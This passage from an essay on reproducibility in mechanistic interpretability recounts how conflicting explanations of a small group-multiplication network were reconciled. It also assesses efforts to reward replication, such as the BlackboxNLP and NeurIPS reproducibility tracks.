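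In their worked example, a neuron helps to detect whether the card that starts in place 5 ends in place 1. Suppose the first rearrangement moves this card to place j, and the second moves whatever is in place k to place 1. The card reaches place 1 only if j = k. The neuron receives 2j − 6 from the first rearrangement and 6 − 2k from the second, so its total input is

(2j − 6) + (6 − 2k) = 2(j − k)

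This is zero exactly when the places match. ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Together the two neurons give 2|j − k|, which is zero only for a match. There are 25 pairs of starting and finishing places, and the 25 test results together identify the combined rearrangement.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had overlooked. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Zhengxuan Wu who defended distributed alignment search.) The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had identified shuffle a small fixed set of vectors among themselves. For the five cards, one such set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The input that a neuron receives from the first rearrangement x is

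b · ρ(x)a

where b is one of the five vectors and a is constant. This equals ρ(x⁻¹)b · a, and ρ(x⁻¹) only ever turns b into one of the five, so the input has at most five possible values. That explains why Stander and colleagues saw so few values, and why Chughtai and colleagues saw matrices in the same kind of network.

Wu and colleagues also used a stricter test than ablation. They turned their explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. If the explanation is right, the program can take shortcuts and still give a high guarantee. The program ran three times as fast as trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained on the card problem. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation. This favours the new explanation, although the same team wrote all the proofs and had more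 reason to work hard on those for its own explanation. The new explanation is also less well confirmed for the other 55% of the networks.

Wu and colleagues describe the third paper as only "a step towards unifying" the first two, though Lan and colleagues write that it reconciled them. It appeared 20 months after the first paper, even though the network is so small that a computer can try all 14,400 possible inputs. The first two teams had both released their code, which helped Stander and colleagues copy the original setup and rule out a difference in the networks. They still needed what they call extensive effort to understand why the two interpretations diverged. Rerunning either team's code would probably have confirmed its measurements, since the disagreement was about what the measurements meant.

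### Whether cheap experiments crowd out checks

Lan and colleagues say checks are scarce because researchers have deadlines and need new papers, while "cleaning work" on small parts of someone else's paper brings little prestige and does little for a career. This explanation fits the case of Miller and colleagues, who rebuilt published circuits mainly as part of creating a library.

The amount of work that needs checking is also growing. Bai and colleagues note that submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, and they expect AI agents to add more. These figures cover all of machine learning, so they show general pressure on reviewers but not a rise in weak interpretability papers.

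Tools that speed up experiments may also speed up checks. At 3.35 hours each, one person could check a thousand human-written repositories in about two years of full-time work. That is little work for a whole field, so the obstacle is more likely to be the lack of reward than the time required. But a check of a few hours mostly finds broken code, missing files and unsupported claims. Gundersen and colleagues often found 40 hours too short even to repeat a paper's experiments, and finding a missing control or a better explanation can take much longer.

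A second objection is that easy access concentrates effort on a few small models. Most of the recent papers surveyed by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues studied weak models, which suggests that this happens. The known results that Bai and colleagues gave their agents also suggest it, since they include the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit, modular addition and finding the largest number in a list, all from small networks.

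This concentration helps with error correction. People could compare results on Othello-GPT and GPT-2 small directly because they used the same weights, and in the group dispute the shared setup made it clear that the disagreement was about interpretation. But a thoroughly checked result may apply only to the models everyone checks. In the rhyme-planning tests, for example, the effect at the newline appeared in the largest Gemma 3 model but not in the smaller ones.

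The third objection is that a fault in shared software or data reaches everyone who uses it. The closest documented examples are fairly limited. The public IOI code probably used far fewer prompts for its averages than users requested. Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small worked as advertised only on passages of up to 128 tokens, and everyone who downloaded them inherited this limit. Neither fault is known to have overturned many papers. That is mildly reassuring, but a fault in a library that nearly everyone uses would be the hardest to notice, since independent teams would share it.

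One repair to shared software can reach all its users. TransformerLens now tests its outputs against the original model code, and people can repeat an experiment in different software, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with the IOI study. But a repair doesn't correct papers already published, because someone still has to rerun their experiments.

### Attempts to reward checking

Several groups have tried to get checks recognised as research. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, held a Reproducibility Challenge in 2026, with submissions due by 31 July. Participants could strengthen a paper's baselines, remove parts of a method to see which matter, test the method on new models or tasks, or evaluate it with different measures. The organisers welcomed negative results and noted that such work often lacks a venue because its scope is narrow.

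These options match the corrections described in earlier sections quite well, and the call cites several of them. It also shows how slowly corrections can spread. It cites Wes Gurnee's 2024 post for the claim that SAE-based tools have "pathological reconstruction errors", but doesn't mention that a fairer random baseline later removed most of the gap in the middle of GPT-2 small. For the claim that linear probes may rely on clues in the text, it cites the paper that found a linear representation of the board in Othello-GPT. This is apparently a mistake, since the previous entry in its reference list is a study of exactly this problem.

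Turnout may be a difficulty as well, since the same workshop's 2025 shared task attracted only a handful of teams.

NeurIPS offers replication studies more prestige. In 2026 it made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a long-running venue for them, an official track. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* accepts confirmations, partial replications and failed replications, as well as studies of AI tools that replicate papers. Researchers must first get their study accepted by the journal TMLR. The study can then receive at most a talk or poster at the December conference in Sydney, and it remains part of TMLR's proceedings.

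This gives a replication credit that hiring committees recognise, but the rules exclude much of the work that interpretability researchers most need to check. The original paper must have appeared at a leading machine learning conference or journal in 2025 or later. Gurnee's post and Bloom's SAE release would not qualify, because both appeared on a forum in 2024. Anthropic's rhyme study probably would not either, because the company published it itself. Journal review also suits a finished study better than a short note about a bug.

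Second Look Research pays people to replicate AI safety papers, including some on interpretability, and ran a fellowship for this in the summer of 2026. The fellows found incomplete code, settings that differed from those in the paper, and projects with no public code at all. Writing up a result sometimes took longer than the engineering. The group now plans to rerun its replications whenever an important new model comes out, at a cost of up to about $5,000 per paper, starting with one part-time undergraduate. This makes sense because most of the effort goes into the first working copy. However, the pilot is tiny, and many of its planned tests concern how closed models behave, not how they work inside.

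The most ambitious proposal, from Lan and colleagues, is continuous public review alongside ordinary peer review. Researchers would post replications, negative results and partial experiments on a shared platform, where others could comment on or continue the work. A public profile would list each person's reviews and contributions, much as programmers use their GitHub pages as a portfolio. The platform would also record which claims depend on which evidence. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert people following those claims.

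They expect some researchers to object that formal standards would discourage new ideas. They answer that the guidelines should be minimal, open to revision and based on evidence from past experiments. To people who think a method that works in practice needs no further checks, they reply that someone still has to define "works" and test the method beyond one benchmark. Both answers are reasonable, but neither deals with the main practical problem. As they acknowledge, the platform needs active users and does not have them yet.

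A record of dependent claims could have helped with Gurnee's result, because the BlackboxNLP organisers might have seen the later baseline. It would have helped less with the group-multiplication dispute, because Stander and colleagues had already stated the conflict in their abstract. What researchers lacked for the next ten months was a better explanation of the network.
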